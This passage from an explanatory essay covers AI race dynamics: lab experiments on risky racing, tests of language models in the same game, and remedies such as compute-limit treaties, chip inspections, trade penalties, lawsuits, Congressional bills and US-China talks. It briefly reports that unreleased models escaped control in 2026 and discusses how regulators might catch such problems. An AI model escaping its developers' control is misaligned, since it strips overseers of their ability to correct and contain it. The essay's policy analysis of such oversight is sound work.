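Contrary to the main prediction, players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The payoffs may partly explain these results. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize. Doing so earns about 99 points on average if the maximum risk is 90% and 103 if it is 60%, compared with 59 for staying Safe and tying.

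The rival's last choice mattered more. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test these patterns.

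Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested language models in the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. People also differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

These rates are weak evidence of how safe the models would be elsewhere. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on how the game works, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters could also change what it did, even though the rules stayed the same.

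### How far the results apply to AI

Like the groups that failed, AI developers do not know where the danger begins. In the Australian experiment, a warning did little good unless it placed the threshold within 10% of its average value. AI experts do not agree on even a wide range. The incidents of 2026 were warnings that something was wrong, but they did not show how much further developers could safely go.

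The stakes in the laboratory were tiny, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A player who dropped a chip raised the risk of losing €15 to save less than €1. A developer who skimps on safety might raise the risk of dying, but could also gain billions of dollars.

Threshold games have no prize for the winner, but competition for a prize could account for about half of the extra danger from racing. In Gan's model, its share is 65% if full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. Fernández Domingos and Han's race has a prize, but each player's recklessness endangers only that player. None of these experiments combines a prize for the winner with a disaster that hits everyone.

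After each round, players in Milinski's game could also see how much everyone had given. AI developers have no such record of one another's safety work. If one stopped taking precautions near the end of the race, as Qwen stopped giving in the last round, its rivals might not notice until it was too late.

On the other hand, the players were mostly anonymous strangers who met for about an hour in groups of up to ten, and Dannenberg's students could send each other only numbers. The chief executives of the leading AI companies know one another and can talk for years.

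## Which remedies carry over to AI

The heads of the leading AI companies have talked about slowing down together, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two meetings in autumn 2026. These talks have not yet limited what anyone may build. Governments have used bans, trade penalties, legal duties and national regulation against other shared harms, but each worked under conditions that the AI race may not meet.

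### A test ban for AI

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests that other countries could detect from outside, but it let weapons laboratories continue their work by testing underground. A similar treaty on AI might ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Training is the stage at which a developer creates a model, and for the largest models it occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

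Outsiders could detect a large AI data center, but they cannot see what its chips are computing. A data center with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as about 110,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and both take a lot of power. The nuclear test ban negotiators never solved a similar problem, how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes.

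In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check data centers. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then examine some of the chips to see whether the saved copies matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

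Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. But if the country never registered those 1,000 chips, the inspectors have no chance of finding them by sampling registered chips.

Unregistered chips are an obstacle. Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that Chinese users smuggled in or use remotely. If so, the United States already loses track of many chips that its companies design. New chips would be easier to track because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. China's colistin ban had the same advantage, since the ministry could act through a limited number of producers.

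A limit on computing power would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third each year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep capabilities from rising. As the limit fell, inspectors would have more and more data centers to check.

Even perfect inspections would not give developers a substitute for the banned work, as underground testing was for atmospheric tests. Developers under a ban could still improve products built on existing models, or build narrow systems for tasks such as designing proteins. Customers would gain a lot from this work, especially if Kapoor and colleagues are right that organizations are slow to absorb new AI. But it would not give a developer or a country much of a lead over its rivals, which is a large part of what they are racing for.

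Safety research is also an imperfect substitute. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work advances capabilities and some requires advanced systems. A developer could therefore describe a forbidden training run as safety research, and that description might be accurate. Governments may also hesitate to share safety methods with a rival that could use them to build stronger AI.

### Gibbons on nuclear analogies

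In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. The following year, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons finds a comparison with nuclear launch authority partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can also make a decision that affects millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas much of the harm from AI would come later, when people used a released model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is no nuclear equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool with so many uses.

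This is a good objection to relying on a test ban alone, because a limit on new training runs would not affect models already in use, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is a weaker objection to studying the 1963 treaty, whose history helps explain why rivals could stop testing in the air and why AI developers may find it harder to stop. Gibbons's essay calls for giving the US government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, not for a faster race.

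### Trade penalties and chips

A climate club would penalize outsiders with a tariff, but a country that wanted to penalize an AI racer would more likely withhold chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

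The more a deal favors the United States, the more pressure it will take to get China to sign. Suppose China values continuing the race at −3 and a deal that leaves it permanently behind at −4. It would refuse the deal. If losing access to American chips lowered the value of racing to −6, China would do better to accept. But if the deal let China draw level, and China valued that at −1, the United States would not need a threat.

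The United States has some leverage. Mahmood puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4% of America's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he added that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under license, while it tries to build its own. That leverage will weaken as China needs fewer American chips. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

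A penalty changes behavior only if the other side can avoid it. Countries could avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions by joining the treaty. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. The United States has not publicly offered to relax these restrictions if China slows its AI development, so they help the United States stay ahead but don't yet give China an incentive for restraint.

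Some American policymakers want a longer lead over China before they negotiate. Mahmood reports estimates that American developers are six to twelve months ahead, and says these policymakers want as much as two years. They hope China would then prefer an early deal to a worse one later. But if the lead is nine months and tighter controls cut China's progress to half the American speed, the lead would grow by six months a year and would take two and a half years to reach two years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay like that can make a pause less attractive, because AI gets further ahead of safety.

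Mahmood also doubts that unequal rivals can reach such a deal. Past arms treaties between two powers came when they were roughly equal, or when the weaker side decided it could not win and accepted being behind. The 1963 test ban is a partial exception, because the United States then had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But that treaty left both countries free to improve their weapons, so the Soviet Union did not have to accept a permanent disadvantage.

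The size of the prize is the main limit on trade penalties. In the earlier game with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a side that raced alone gained 0.5, half the value of winning. A trade penalty would have to exceed that gain to make restraint the better choice. Governments that expect the winner to dominate the world will not consider any loss of trade that large. Paying them to hold back would run into the same problem. Britain can afford to pay drug companies for antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve, but nobody could afford to buy out a country that thought it was about to win control of the world's most powerful technology.

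### Lawsuits and legal duties

Liability works best for disasters that people survive, but some plaintiffs are asking a court to act before any catastrophe. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

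The plaintiffs face at least two difficulties. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a chance of future disaster. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies they sued. If those companies stopped for a year while Chinese developers continued, they would lose a lead of six to twelve months.

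The suit could also discourage executives from warning about AI's dangers, because lawyers will advise them to stop if their warnings become evidence against their companies. Rivals and governments would then know less about how dangerous developers think AI is, which would make it harder for them to trust one another to slow down.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to act against a grave danger.

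The International Court of Justice applied such a duty to climate change in July 2025, when it advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and may owe reparations if they fail. The opinion is not binding, and the United States left the Paris Agreement six months later. Australia and New Zealand had more success when they took France to the same court over its atmospheric nuclear tests, but France could move its tests underground. An order to fall behind in AI would demand much more of a government, and neither the United States nor China generally accepts that the court can hear cases against it without its consent.

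### Developers who ask for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Asking for the tools first makes sense, because rivals that cannot check on one another have little reason to trust a pause. Employees can also supply some of the evidence rivals need, since they will probably know if their company skips a safety test.

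Dario Amodei followed up his September call for a slowdown, which the heads of rival companies had supported, with a more detailed proposal in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for the leading developers. It would include:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one

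Amodei opposes a general pause. A 90-day wait is a much smaller step, but it could matter most when AI research is moving fastest. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the takeoff lasts only three months, so a single wait would double the time safety researchers have for the most dangerous stage.

If Chinese developers did not wait too, each wait would shrink the American lead. Two waits of 90 days would use up a lead of six months, while a lead of a year would last through six waits of 60 days. The United States could therefore go first for a while, but not indefinitely. The objection that a slowdown would help China catch up is stronger in this form, because it depends on how long the slowdown lasts and what China does in the meantime.

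Other critics suspect the companies of serving themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The worry is reasonable. If safety evaluations cost $100 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $100 million. Rules that apply only to the strongest models would spare most small companies but could still make it harder for a new company to catch up with the leaders. A common waiting period would also tend to keep the leaders in their current order.

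Still, the leaders would have to let in outside evaluators and give the government power to stop their most valuable projects. If they only wanted to keep out competitors, they could ask for something less intrusive.

The companies have already made one set of weaker promises. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

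Like the Paris Agreement, the accord was easy to join because it has no penalties. It could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find. But each company still has the same reason to cut corners, and Mahmood suspects that the accord may give companies that are losing money an excuse to spend less on computing power. A private agreement with real limits may break American antitrust law if competitors agree to delay their products. A law that applied to all of them would avoid this problem.

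### National rules before international ones

Blomquist and colleagues think such laws could come before a global agreement. Nuclear power safety developed mainly through national regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the United States made its reactors safer, and the changes later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety also began with responses to local accidents or contamination. Starting at home uses existing regulators and keeps responsibility on those who create the danger. If governments call something a global problem too early, that responsibility may be spread too thinly.

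Blomquist's team also notes that a powerful country may provide a global public good for its own reasons, whatever others contribute. The United States could do this by setting safety standards for its own leading developers. The team finds climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic less encouraging, because without collective action, markets continued to favor fossil fuels and did not supply vaccines fairly. It warns against safety rules that would keep poorer countries from using AI for their own development.

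Two differences limit the lesson from nuclear power. An AI developer that waits may lose its lead, whereas an American reactor that shuts down for repairs gives foreign reactors no advantage. Regulators could also study the Three Mile Island accident afterward, but national rules on AI may not have time to improve this way if the first major accident is irreversible.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals on advanced AI from members of Congress, none of which was law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

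| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

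Salib and Goldstein recount that the escapes that alarmed the industry in 2026 involved unreleased models, so requiring approval before release would not have been enough to prevent them. The SAFE AI Act's inside evaluators would have a better chance of catching such problems, but most of the proposal's measures would take 18 months to start. That is as long as the whole takeoff lasts in Gan's scenario when developers race.

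The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to dealing with the race itself, because a limit on capability growth would slow all American developers at once, though it would not bind Chinese ones. According to another Transformer analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation became much more likely when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. But a bill would still need Trump's signature, and he opposes strong regulation of AI.

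### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest agreement so far came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government published nearly the same commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

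Neither text limits training, provides for inspections or sets penalties. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered the steps important. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. The hotline didn't make either country stop testing, and the treaty had other causes, but the hotline gave their leaders a quick way to clear up a misunderstanding.

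An AI channel might do a little more than that. If one government told the other about a model that had escaped control, both might come to see the danger in a similar way. This would help because disagreement about the danger can start a race by itself. But a government that reports an incident also reveals how capable its AI is and how poorly it controls that AI, so each may prefer to keep quiet.

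On November 10, Bessent said that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests is easier than agreeing on limits, because a country can use the tests to make its models safer without giving up its lead. But a developer could also use a good test of dangerous abilities to improve those abilities.

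Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The evidence for what they agreed is weaker because it comes mainly from the American side. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

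According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. These statements are compatible with Bessent's but much less specific, and the account does not mention a military agreement.

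A rule on human involvement would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gives up much by promising this, since no general wants to lose control of his forces. But the rule would be hard to check, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a computer chose its target. It would also cover only how armies use AI, leaving companies free to build more capable models.

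The leaders were further apart on regulation. Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that he had also been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent regards an American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and sees no conflict between competing and agreeing on military safeguards. There may be no conflict if the safeguards let both sides keep their places in the race, but an agreement to slow down would mean risking the lead that Bessent wants to protect.

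Only the United States and China would have to agree at first, which is an advantage over climate change. They are also talking more often than a year ago. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes they left open in November.
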